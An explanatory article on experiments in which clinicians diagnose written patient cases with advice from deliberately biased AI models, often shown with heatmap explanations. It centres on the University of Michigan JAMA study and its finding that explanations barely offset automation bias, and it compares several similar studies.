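# Vignette experiments that give clinicians deliberately biased diagnostic models with explanations

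## What is a vignette experiment with a deliberately biased model?

A clinical vignette is a written patient case that a clinician diagnoses or treats as part of a study. In some vignette experiments, the clinician also gets advice from an AI model that the researchers have made wrong on purpose. The researchers want to know whether clinicians follow the bad advice, and whether an explanation of the model's prediction helps them notice the error.

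Suppose an 82-year-old woman is in hospital with acute respiratory failure, meaning her lungs no longer supply enough oxygen to her blood. The cause may be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways), or a combination of these. A model rates pneumonia as likely because it gives a high pneumonia score to everyone aged 80 or over. A coloured overlay on her chest X-ray marks the regions that most affected the score, and it covers her collarbones and spine instead of her lungs. She does not have pneumonia, so a doctor who follows the score will give her unnecessary antibiotics and may miss the real cause.

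This patient is invented, but the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray very like hers. The patient in that X-ray had no pneumonia, and the highlighted regions lay outside the lungs, but some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. The image comes from the best-known experiment of this kind, which JAMA published in December 2023. The research team had trained the model behind the highlights to predict age, then presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia.

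### Why researchers use written cases

A vignette is usually a short case history of a fictitious patient in a realistic situation. *Patient factors that influence clinicians’ decision making in self-management support*, a study of Dutch general practice, defines it in roughly this way. The Michigan group starts from real patients. For a later experiment, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) used the cases of 45 people treated for respiratory failure at a large academic hospital, changing small details to protect their privacy. Each case gave the patient's symptoms, medical history, current medicines, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely each of the three diseases was to be contributing, then chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia,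 diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for COPD.

The main advantage of vignettes over real encounters is that every clinician assesses the same case, so differences in their answers cannot come from differences between patients. *Applying Nociplastic Pain Criteria in Chronic Musculoskeletal Conditions* describes this as "identical presentation of scenarios". Researchers can also assign features of the case at random, and *Surveys in clinical research* adds that vignettes cost little. The same guidance warns that a static summary may be a less robust test than a real encounter.

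Researchers use written cases in these experiments more for safety than for convenience. It would be unethical for a hospital to give its doctors a model it knew to be wrong about real patients. In a written case, researchers can plant an error, which is a deliberately wrong prediction, without any patient receiving the wrong drug. Malhotra and Wig (2004), in *Standardized "Malhotra-Wig Vignettes" for Research in India*, listed the avoidance of ethical dilemmas among the advantages of written cases.

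Researchers can also mark the answers, because they have a reference diagnosis for each patient. Jabbour and colleagues took as correct the diagnosis that several physicians reached by reviewing the patient's hospital records. Experts can disagree when diagnosing respiratory failure, so some answers marked as mistakes may be defensible. This matters less because the same answer key applies to clinicians with and without the AI, and the experiment compares the two.

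To measure that difference, researchers need each clinician's baseline accuracy, the share of assessments they get right before they see any AI output. In the 2025 experiment, every participant worked through nine cases, the first three without AI to establish the baseline and the other six with the model's scores.

### How a model becomes wrong in one direction

A diagnostic model learns from thousands of past images, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and the model can use any pattern in the images that improves the match, even one unrelated to disease. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hospital where patients with pacemakers happen to have heart failure unusually often. A model trained on that hospital's images can do well by detecting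 pacemakers. The pacemaker is then a shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

Models can easily learn shortcuts because X-rays contain so much information about the person. The same team found that neural networks could recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the feature above a random patient who lacks it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team then built training sets in which an attribute such as sex matched heart failure exactly, and tested the resulting models on patients among whom the two were unrelated. The AUROC for detecting heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on data without the skew. When the match is that extreme, a network often predicts the attribute instead of the disease.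 The age model in the JAMA experiment reproduces this behaviour directly.

A model can also use a correlation legitimately. Older adults are at greater risk of pneumonia, as the 2020 paper points out, and a model that gives age some weight may perform better. The fault in the case of the 82-year-old is that her age determines the model's diagnosis, whatever her lungs look like.

Models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays are prone to a well-documented shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the air around it, and a model can learn to detect the tube, which shows on later X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which a network scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. The network therefore did worse on patients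 who may still need a diagnosis, where a doctor would most want help. Pedersen and colleagues also tested MedCLIP, a newer model that learned from both images and medical text. The gap was much smaller (0.840 against 0.812), but they still found signs of a shortcut. They advise caution because some of the labels recording which images contained a drain were wrong.

Ordinary testing can miss this kind of fault. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, pooled X-rays from two institutions, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of its images and the other in 1.2%. Sorting the images by institution, without looking for disease, gave a score of 0.861. A network trained on the pooled set scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions but 0.815 on images from a third. Testing it only at the first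 two would have overstated how well it worked elsewhere.

A model with random error makes estimates that are too high for some patients and too low for others, without disadvantaging any one group, while a systematically biased model is wrong in the same direction for a whole group. Two models may have the same overall accuracy even if only one is systematically biased. The affected group may also be one that medicine already serves badly. Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, reports work at MIT in which the models best at predicting race and sex from chest X-rays also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups.

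Systematic bias is also useful in an experiment on explanations because it has a cause that an explanation might reveal. A random error may not leave any recognisable trace, whereas a model that relies on age should keep using the image features that indicate age.

### What the explanations show

A heatmap explanation is a layer of colour over an image, with the strongest colour on the regions that most affected the model's score. The Michigan experiment made its heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a common method. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, such a map answers the question "where is the model looking". The map marks a place, and the reader has to work out what the model found there. When Jabbour and colleagues trained a network to estimate age in 2020, the strongest colour was around joints and bones, so they inferred that the network was using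 bone density.

A feature explanation names, in a list or chart, the items in a patient's record that most affected the prediction, such as age or a laboratory value. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Closer inspection showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest, which a doctor would recognize as odd without special training.

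### Measuring what the advice does

The measures can be defined using ten invented patients with respiratory failure. Five have pneumonia and five, including the 82-year-old, do not. A clinician working alone recognises pneumonia in four of the five who have it and correctly rules it out in three of the five who do not.

Her accuracy, the share of all her answers that are right, is 70% (seven in ten). Her sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom she identifies, is 80% (four in five). Her specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom she clears, is 60% (three in five). The pneumonia she missed is a false negative, and the two patients she wrongly diagnosed with pneumonia are false positives.

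Now she sees the biased model's high score for the 82-year-old, whom she had correctly cleared, and changes her mind. Specificity drops to 40% and accuracy to 60%, while sensitivity stays where it was. Accuracy has fallen by ten percentage points, the plain difference between 70% and 60%. (In relative terms she has lost a seventh of her correct answers, or about 14%, which is why the unit matters.)

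Ten patients are also too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of a study. The interval is roughly 40% to 89% for seven right answers out of ten, but about 67% to 73% for 700 out of 1,000. If the interval around a difference between groups includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, and researchers call the result not statistically significant.

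The clinician who followed the wrong advice about the 82-year-old showed overreliance, which medical writers often call automation bias. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) discusses it alongside under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. Because a clinician can make the same mistake as the model without seeing its advice, researchers measure overreliance by comparing clinicians who saw the wrong advice with clinicians who did not.

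Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish rejecting correct advice from following wrong advice, so some researchers measure the two separately. The acceptance rate is the share of cases in which the clinician adopted the advice, among those where she was wrong at first and the advice was right. The resistance rate is the share in which she kept her own answer, among those where she was right at first and the advice was wrong.

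To see why both are needed, suppose that the model is wrong about two of the ten patients, both aged over 80 and both correctly cleared by the clinician, and right about the other eight, including the three she got wrong. Four ways of responding to it give these results:

| Response to the model's advice | Acceptance | Resistance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all of it | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 70% |
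| Changes only the answer on the 82-year-old | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 60% |
| Follows all of it | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 80% |
| Follows it only when it is right | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 100% |

The clinician who ignores all of the model's advice is never misled by it, but gains nothing from it. The one who follows all of it misdiagnoses both of the older patients she had got right alone, even though her average accuracy across all patients improves.

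Real figures fall between these extremes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer. The physicians accepted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and resisted incorrect advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. If they had always deferred to the assistant, the second figure would have been near zero. But the assistant's errors were not planted, and only 48 of the 736 decisions paired a correct physician with incorrect advice, so the confidence interval for resistance is wide, from 51.0% to 78.4%. Researchers can get more such cases by planting errors.

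Calculating the two rates also requires each clinician's answer to the same case before and after the advice. In its 2025 experiment, the Michigan group collected only one answer per case, so it could not calculate the rates directly. Instead, it inferred overreliance from the drop in accuracy on cases where the model was wrong. This comparison between groups is sound, but it does not show which clinicians gave up a correct answer.

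### The hope under test

Regulators and many researchers have expected explanations to be a safeguard. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The argument is that if the 82-year-old's doctor sees the colour on bone, he will realise that the score has nothing to do with her lungs and disregard it.

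Some evidence supports this. Researchers who examined models for detecting COVID-19 found that they relied on markers and borders in the images instead of signs in the lungs, and according to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, they recommended that explanation methods be required before clinical use. But those researchers were specialists investigating a model, while a clinician at work has one patient, one map and a decision to make. For the safeguard to work, the bias has to show in the explanation, and the clinician has to read the explanation correctly, know that the highlighted feature is irrelevant, set the score aside and reach the right diagnosis without it.

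A vignette experiment can test the whole process at once, from explanation to diagnosis. The researchers randomly assign clinicians to two groups, show both the same biased predictions, and give only one group the explanations. If explanations help as hoped, that group should lose much less accuracy. The researchers also include a reasonably accurate standard model with no built-in error, because an explanation that made clinicians distrust every prediction would protect them from the biased model but also keep them from benefiting from a good one.

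## What did the University of Michigan experiment do, and what did it find?

The Michigan team wanted to test the assumption in American medical regulation that clinicians who can see the reasons behind software advice will notice when the advice is bad. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist and one of the study's senior authors, said in the university's announcement that explanations could reduce the risks of a biased model if they helped clinicians identify its faulty reasoning.

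### The guidance that prompted the experiment

In December 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate software that advises clinicians as a medical device if it meets four criteria. Criterion 1 bars the software from analysing medical images or signals from tests and sensors. Criterion 2 limits it to medical information such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines, and Criterion 3 requires it to support a health professional's decisions. Criterion 4, which concerns explanations, requires it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

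The FDA interprets these criteria in non-binding guidance. It published drafts in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. The Michigan survey opened in April 2022, before the final version, and its results appeared while that version was in force. According to FDA's *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), a webinar on the new text, developers could satisfy Criterion 4 with a plain-language description of how they had built and validated the algorithm, covering the logic or methods, the data and the results of clinical validation. The software should also show relevant information about the individual patient, including anything important that is unknown.

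The agency has since replaced that version twice, on 6 January and 29 January 2026. The current text, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), keeps all four criteria, which come from the Act, but the FDA now expects less under the fourth. Developers may summarise their "general approach" at a level of detail that suits the user, and should avoid overloading clinicians with information. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, welcome this as a relief for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. They also note that the FDA made the changes without seeking public comment, and question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

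The 2026 text also moves the discussion of automation bias to Criterion 4. The FDA says this bias can lead users to follow incorrect advice, or to fail to act because no prompt appeared. It expects the bias to be stronger in urgent situations, when users have too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails Criterion 4, as the FDA confirmed in its March 2026 webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*.

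The FDA's evidence for this concern is thin. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, points out that the agency still cites only one paper, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. The Michigan experiment provides much more direct evidence because it measured overreliance among hospital clinicians in 2022, but it doesn't show that urgency makes overreliance worse, because the researchers did not vary the time available.

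The experiment is also an imperfect test of Criterion 4. A model that reads chest X-rays fails Criterion 1, so the FDA would regulate it as a device however good its explanations were. The agency's recommendations also don't include heatmaps. They cover facts about the model as a whole, such as whether its developers tested it on patients like the one being treated. Learning that nobody had validated the pneumonia score in people over 80 would give a doctor a different reason for caution than seeing a heatmap highlight a collarbone. The Michigan team tested the general idea behind the criterion, using one common kind of explanation.

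In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks before and after they reach the market. The paper does not change any of the four criteria.

### How the researchers ran the experiment

The experiment was an online survey of hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, run from April 2022 to January 2023. Clinicians were eligible if they cared for patients with acute respiratory failure and did not work only in outpatient settings. Half of the participants were 34 or younger. The analysis covers the 457 people who were randomised and completed at least one vignette. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a news report for radiologists, gives 572 participants, but the team's results and the trial registration both give 457.

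Most of these clinicians had little preparation for judging a model. According to AuntMinnie, 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased based on patient demographics, and only 31.6% said they had used decision-support tools before.

Each clinician received nine vignettes. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the first two came without AI and measured baseline accuracy, the next six included a model's predictions, and the last included a hypothetical colleague's opinion instead. In every vignette the clinician assessed pneumonia, heart failure and COPD separately, so a complete survey contained 27 diagnostic assessments. The clinician also chose antibiotics, steroids, intravenous diuretics, any combination of these, or no treatment.

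According to the University of Michigan trial's public registry entry, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, participants in the six AI vignettes saw a score from 0 to 100 for how likely each disease was to be causing the patient's condition. In three of these vignettes, all three scores came from the standard model. In the other three, one score came from a systematically biased model and the other two came from the standard model. Participants did not know which kind of prediction they were seeing.

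There were three biased models, and each clinician saw only one of them:

| Disease | When the biased model always gave a high likelihood |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| COPD | The researchers had applied a processing filter to the X-ray |

The registration describes these models as "biased against" each disease, which is confusing because all three diagnose the disease too often. The first two biases depend on the patient, while the third depends on how someone processed the image. The third therefore resembles the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found in a network that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Clinicians may have found this bias harder to recognise because image filters are less familiar to them than a patient's age.

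The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of the three biases and to see scores either alone (231 clinicians) or with heatmaps (226). An even split would put about 76 clinicians in each of the six groups, which is a small number for comparing one bias with another.

The heatmaps used Grad-CAM and appeared only when a score was above 50, so a clinician could see anywhere from zero to three maps for one patient. A model that misses a disease gives it a low score, which would leave the clinician with no map to check. The experiment therefore tested whether heatmaps help people reject a false alarm, but could show little about whether they help people catch a missed disease. This did not limit the tests of the three planted biases, because the biased score was always high.

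The team also made the faults easy to see. In the university's example of a standard prediction for a patient with pneumonia, the colour covers part of the lung. The biased models' maps highlighted only regions unrelated to the disease. Sarah Jabbour, a doctoral student and the study's first author, told The Hospitalist that the team considered these maps "obvious" and expected participants to notice that the model was wrong and stop relying on it.

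### What happened to accuracy

The main outcome was the share of all diagnostic assessments that matched the reference diagnosis. Without AI, clinicians got 73.0% right. The table shows the percentage-point change from that baseline in each condition, along with the accuracy levels AuntMinnie reported.

| Condition | Accuracy | Change from baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – | 68.3% to 77.8% (accuracy) |
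| Standard model, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The difference between the last two rows is 2.3 points in favour of the heatmaps, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. (Subtracting the rounded figures gives 2.2.)

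The biased model raised the share of wrong answers from 27.0% to 38.3%, a large increase of 11.3 points, or roughly two fifths. Each vignette has three assessments, so this amounts to about one additional wrong answer for every three patients. The gain from the standard model was about a quarter as large as the loss from the biased one.

The experiment gives weak evidence that explanations made a good model more useful. The university's announcement contrasts the 4.4-point gain from the standard model with heatmaps and the "only" 2.9-point gain without them. That 1.5-point gap is smaller than the 2.3-point difference that the team reported as not significant for the biased model, and the intervals for the two gains overlap for most of their length. Still, the result gives no sign that heatmaps discouraged clinicians from relying on a good model, which is one of the risks that the standard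 condition allows researchers to check.

The intervals are wider than they would be if the answers were independent. Two baseline vignettes from 457 clinicians yield at most 2,742 assessments. If those were independent, the interval around 73.0% would run from about 71.3% to 74.7%. The reported interval is nearly three times as wide, probably because the answers are related. Each clinician gives several answers, and many clinicians answer about the same patient. If a patient is unusually difficult, a hundred clinicians may all get the same question wrong, and their answers contain much less information than a hundred answers about different patients.

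### Why specificity fell

According to The Hospitalist, the loss of accuracy from the biased model came mainly from a fall in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly clear. This is because a model that always gives a high score can push a clinician from "no" to "yes", but gives her no reason to change a "yes" to a "no".

Suppose a clinician assesses 20 invented patients aged over 80, eight of whom have pneumonia. Working alone, she finds six of the eight cases and correctly rules out pneumonia in nine of the other 12 patients, so her sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are all 75%. She then sees a high pneumonia score for every patient and, as a result, changes five of her answers to "pneumonia". One of these five patients has the disease and four do not. She now finds seven of the eight cases but rules out pneumonia in only five of the other 12 patients.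 Her sensitivity rises to 88%, but her specificity falls to 42% and her accuracy to 60%.

The example also shows that a biased score can be correct. For a patient over 80 who has pneumonia, the biased model is right by accident, and a clinician who follows it reaches the correct diagnosis. The size of the measured loss therefore depends on how many patients in the biased vignettes had the disease in question. If all of them had it, following the model would have raised accuracy for that disease. The registration doesn't specify how many did, so the 11.3-point loss describes the cases the researchers chose and is not a fixed property of the biased models.

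The Hospitalist reports that adding explanations did little to restore specificity. This was despite every planted bias producing a high score, and so a heatmap that the clinician could inspect, which might have helped prevent false positives.

### How much the heatmaps recovered

The recovered share is the fraction of the lost accuracy that a safeguard restores. Here it is 2.3 divided by 11.3, or about 20%. Dividing the ends of the interval by 11.3 gives a range from about −24% to 64%. A negative share would mean that the heatmaps reduced accuracy further.

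That range is only approximate, because the loss of 11.3 points is itself an estimate, with an interval from 7.2 to 15.5. A recovery of 2.3 points would be 32% of a 7.2-point loss and 15% of a 15.5-point loss. The loss and the recovery are also both calculated from accuracy with the biased model and no heatmaps, so if that accuracy was low by chance, both would be overestimated. A proper interval for the ratio would have to account for this, which requires the individual answers.

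The best single estimate is that the heatmaps gave a modest benefit of 2.3 points, but this difference was not statistically significant. The data are about as compatible with no effect as with a recovery of 4 or 5 points, which would be worth having, and they also allow for a small amount of harm.

By a rough calculation, the experiment could reliably detect only a large benefit. The width of the interval implies a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) of about 2.5 points. With that much uncertainty, the experiment had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if the real difference was at least about 7 points, or more than 60% of the loss. If the real benefit were 2.3 points, an identical experiment would find it significant only about one time in seven. To detect a benefit that small reliably, the team would have needed nine or ten times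 as many clinicians, and probably more patient cases as well.

Some descriptions of the result are stronger than the data support. The published conclusion is that the explanations "did not mitigate" the harm, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they had "seemingly no effect", but the data are also compatible with a small or moderate effect. The registered hypothesis was only that explanations would help clinicians "partially recover" their performance, not that clinicians would stop relying on the model. A recovery of a fifth is in the predicted direction, although the experiment cannot confirm it.

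The evidence is much stronger that the heatmaps were not enough to prevent the loss in accuracy. Clinicians who saw them still lost 9.1 points, with an interval of 4.9 to 13.2, well away from zero. Even if the heatmaps recovered 7.2 points, the most favourable end of the interval for the difference, more than a third of the 11.3-point loss would remain. The paper's conclusion that clinicians may be unable to act as a failsafe against flawed AI rests on this result, and it holds whether the heatmaps recovered none of the loss or half of it.

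### Weak points in the design

Every clinician assessed the two baseline cases first, so any difference between those cases and later ones could partly reflect case order. If clinicians improved as they got used to the format, their unaided accuracy by the fourth or fifth case would have been higher than 73.0%, and the true loss from the biased model would be larger than 11.3 points. If they got tired or careless, the true loss would be smaller. The 2.9-point gain from the standard model is more vulnerable to this problem than the loss, because a small practice effect could account for all of it.

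The order of the cases matters less for two other comparisons. Clinicians with scores alone were 14.2 points more accurate with the standard model than with the biased one, and both sets of answers come from the six AI vignettes in the middle of the survey. Order matters even less when comparing clinicians with and without heatmaps. The researchers assigned them to those groups at random, and both groups followed the same sequence, so practice and fatigue should have affected them equally. The order of the cases therefore casts some doubt on the size of the loss in accuracy, but hardly any on the finding that heatmaps recovered little of it.

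The baseline was also short, with two vignettes giving only six assessments per clinician. The patients in them may have been easier or harder to diagnose than those in the biased vignettes. Older patients, for example, often have several illnesses at once, which could make their cases more difficult with or without a model. According to the registration, the researchers randomised which vignettes each participant saw, which should even out some of the differences. But the registration doesn't show whether the baseline cases included as many patients over 80, or with a high body mass index, as the biased ones.

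Researchers register a trial publicly so that readers can check whether they chose their main outcome before seeing the data. Without that check, a team that measures several outcomes could present whichever looks best as the one it had planned. The Michigan team finished collecting data on 31 January 2023 and first posted its registration on 17 October 2023, two months before publication, so the entry cannot show what the team planned beforehand.

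The late registration is a modest weakness. Accuracy across all the assessments is the obvious main outcome for a study like this, and the biased model reduced it by too much for the loss to be an artefact of choosing among a few measures. Selective reporting also tends to favour positive findings, but the result that attracted attention was the failure of a safeguard. The registration date matters more for the secondary outcomes, treatment choice and accuracy for each disease, because a team has more freedom over which of those differences to emphasise.

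The researchers acknowledged other limits, according to The Hospitalist. They used a web-based survey, which differs from a clinical setting, and their participants were younger than average. They also studied the clinicians who make treatment decisions, whereas other specialists might have understood the explanations better. A radiologist, for example, may find an explanation that highlights the spine more suspicious than a nurse practitioner does. In an accompanying JAMA editorial, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues wrote that the time pressure many clinicians face would probably make automation bias worse. If so, the survey may have understated the problem.

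### The one prediction that was biased

In each biased vignette, only one of the three scores came from the biased model, but the main outcome counts the clinician's answers on all three diseases equally. The fall for the disease that the bias affected could therefore be much larger than the 11.3-point fall in the combined figure.

The simplest assumption is that the biased score lowered accuracy only for its own disease and not for the other two. The 11.3-point overall loss would then come from a third of the answers, so accuracy for that disease would drop by three times as much, or about 34 points. If clinicians began at 73% on that disease, they would end at about 39%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

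The drop would be larger if the other two scores, which came from the standard model, helped clinicians as much as in the standard vignettes. Each unaffected disease would then have gained 2.9 points, and the affected one would have to lose about 40 to produce the same total.

But the bias could also have spread to the other answers. A doctor who believes that pneumonia explains the patient's breathlessness may look less carefully for heart failure and get that diagnosis wrong. The pneumonia score would then have caused a mistake about heart failure, and the loss for pneumonia itself would be less than 34 points. A doctor who noticed the false pneumonia score might also stop trusting the other two scores and reject correct advice. For a hospital, the damage would be severe but limited to one disease if the bias stayed with pneumonia, whereas if it spread, a single faulty score would undermine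 the whole diagnosis.

The same problem affects the recovered share. Clinicians in the heatmap group also saw maps for the two standard scores whenever those scores were above 50. In the standard vignettes, the group with heatmaps was 1.5 points more accurate than the group without them. If the maps helped equally with the two standard scores in the biased vignettes, they would add about 1 point to overall accuracy (two thirds of 1.5). That would leave only about 1.3 of the 2.3 points to attribute to clinicians recognising the bias, and the recovered share would fall from 20% to about 12%. The 1.5-point difference could be due to chance, so this estimate illustrates the problem but does not correct the published figure.

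The combined figures that the team published as its main result, and repeated in its public statements, don't show whether clinicians lost 34 points on one diagnosis or smaller amounts on all three. Separate accuracy figures for each disease would show this, and the team listed them as a secondary outcome in the registration.

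## Do other experiments with wrong AI advice agree?

Other researchers who planted wrong advice in medical cases also found that clinicians did worse when they received it. None found that explaining the advice reliably prevented this, although most of their experiments were too small to rule out a partial benefit. Most of this work appeared between 2021 and 2024, and the researchers usually wrote the "AI" advice themselves instead of running a model.

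In the Michigan experiment, the AI's errors followed a rule based on something like the patient's age, while the other teams mostly scattered errors across individual cases, so clinicians had no pattern to discover.

### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose a drug for patients with major depression. Each clinician worked through 17 written scenarios. Five had no advice and served as the baseline. The other 12 included a drug recommendation, which in four cases was a poor choice for the patient.

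The team told participants that each recommendation came from a different machine-learning model, so that they wouldn't form a general view of the AI's accuracy. This also kept them from learning any one model's patterns, as a doctor might learn that a particular tool always flags pneumonia in older patients.

Five senior specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. A clinician's score for a scenario was the rating of the drug she picked. Some recommendations came with no explanation and others with one of three kinds:

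- A placebo explanation said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. It allowed the team to separate the effect of seeing any explanation from the effect of its content.
- A feature explanation listed four items from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction.
- A rule-based explanation gave relevant prescribing advice, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

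| Condition | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.357 | 0.333 to 0.381 |
| Correct advice, all conditions together | 0.384 | 0.365 to 0.403 |
| Wrong advice, no explanation | 0.298 | 0.250 to 0.345 |
| Wrong advice, placebo explanation | 0.311 | 0.262 to 0.359 |
| Wrong advice, feature explanation | 0.262 | 0.214 to 0.310 |
| Wrong advice, rule-based explanation | 0.327 | 0.277 to 0.376 |

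Across all four conditions, wrong advice lowered the mean score to 0.299, which was 0.058 (about a sixth) below the score without advice. Correct advice raised the mean score by 0.027, which was not statistically significant. There were twice as many correct recommendations as wrong ones, so the gain and the loss cancelled out, and clinicians scored almost the same with advice (0.356) as without it. They would have scored 0.667 if they had always chosen the recommended drug.

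Jacobs and colleagues concluded that feature explanations lowered accuracy when the advice was wrong. But their significant result compares wrong advice plus a feature explanation with no advice, which combines the harm from the advice with any harm from the explanation. The explanation's own effect is estimated by comparing clinicians' accuracy with the explained wrong advice (0.262) and with the same advice unexplained (0.298). If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the interval around that difference runs from roughly −0.10 to +0.03. The apparent benefit of the rule-based explanation, 0.029, is just as uncertain. The experiment gives good evidence that wrong advice does harm, but it doesn't establish that any of the explanations made the harm larger or smaller.

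There is also some reason to doubt the quality of the answers. The team recruited participants through social media over two days and paid them with a $20 gift card. A fifth described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning, a surprisingly large share for a group made up mostly of psychiatrists in 2019. These clinicians chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those with no familiarity, and greater familiarity went with lower scores. They may have been sceptical of the technology, or some may have answered carelessly, which would have made the effects of both the advice and the explanations look smaller than they are.

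### Eight chest X-rays, used three times

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) studied whether doctors treat bad advice differently when it comes from a machine. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Every participant diagnosed the same eight patients, using supplied findings and a suggested diagnosis for each. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system called CHEST-AI, and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson.

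Each participant received wrong advice in two of the eight cases, picked at random. The team wrote false findings to support each false diagnosis, so the advice was consistent and looked plausible.

Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with correct advice, and the other physicians were about 38 points less accurate. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as often.

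The averages hide large differences between individuals. Among radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice and 28% rejected neither. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% rejected neither. That means radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong advice they saw, and the other physicians about 38%.

These are rejection rates and not quite accuracy figures, because the team counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct. A doctor who rejected a false "pneumonia" but wrote down a different wrong diagnosis was still marked correct. The experiment also had no unaided condition, so it can't show how many participants would have made the same mistakes alone.

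In 2022 another research group gave the same eight cases to 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, and varied the explanation. The advice appeared to come from an AI tool and was again wrong in two cases. Half of the design used local explanations, which concern the particular image. A box on the X-ray marked the region behind the diagnosis. The other half used global explanations, which concern how the tool works in general. The physician saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease and read that the tool had found it similar to the patient's. Radiologists on the team prepared both kinds by hand.

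| Advice | Accuracy with a box on the X-ray | Accuracy with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

With correct advice, the boxes gave a clear advantage of 7.5 points. With wrong advice they were 2.5 points worse, but chance could easily produce that difference (a rough interval runs from 11 points worse to 6 points better). Physicians also spent less time on advice that came with a box, and they agreed with it more quickly whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that the boxes worked partly by making physicians readier to accept the diagnosis, which helps only when the diagnosis is right.

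Averaging over all the cases would hide this problem. The tool was right three times out of four, so the boxes are about 5 points ahead overall, even though they did not visibly protect against its errors. A hospital that tested the two displays with a fairly accurate tool would choose the boxes and might never notice the problem.

Only about a quarter of the answers were right when the advice was wrong, whereas the two specialties in the 2021 experiment together rejected about 44% of the wrong advice. The later group marked the diagnosis itself, and this stricter marking probably explains part of the gap. The explanations may also have made the wrong advice more convincing, but neither experiment tested the same wrong advice with and without explanations.

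The third study to use these X-rays is often cited in favour of explanations. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed 222 physicians advice with or without a mark on the image at the site of the disease. Marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among physicians who were not radiologists, which brought them level with the radiologists. The radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not significant. But all of the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether marks help physicians reject bad advice.

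### Larger losses in mammography and lung screening

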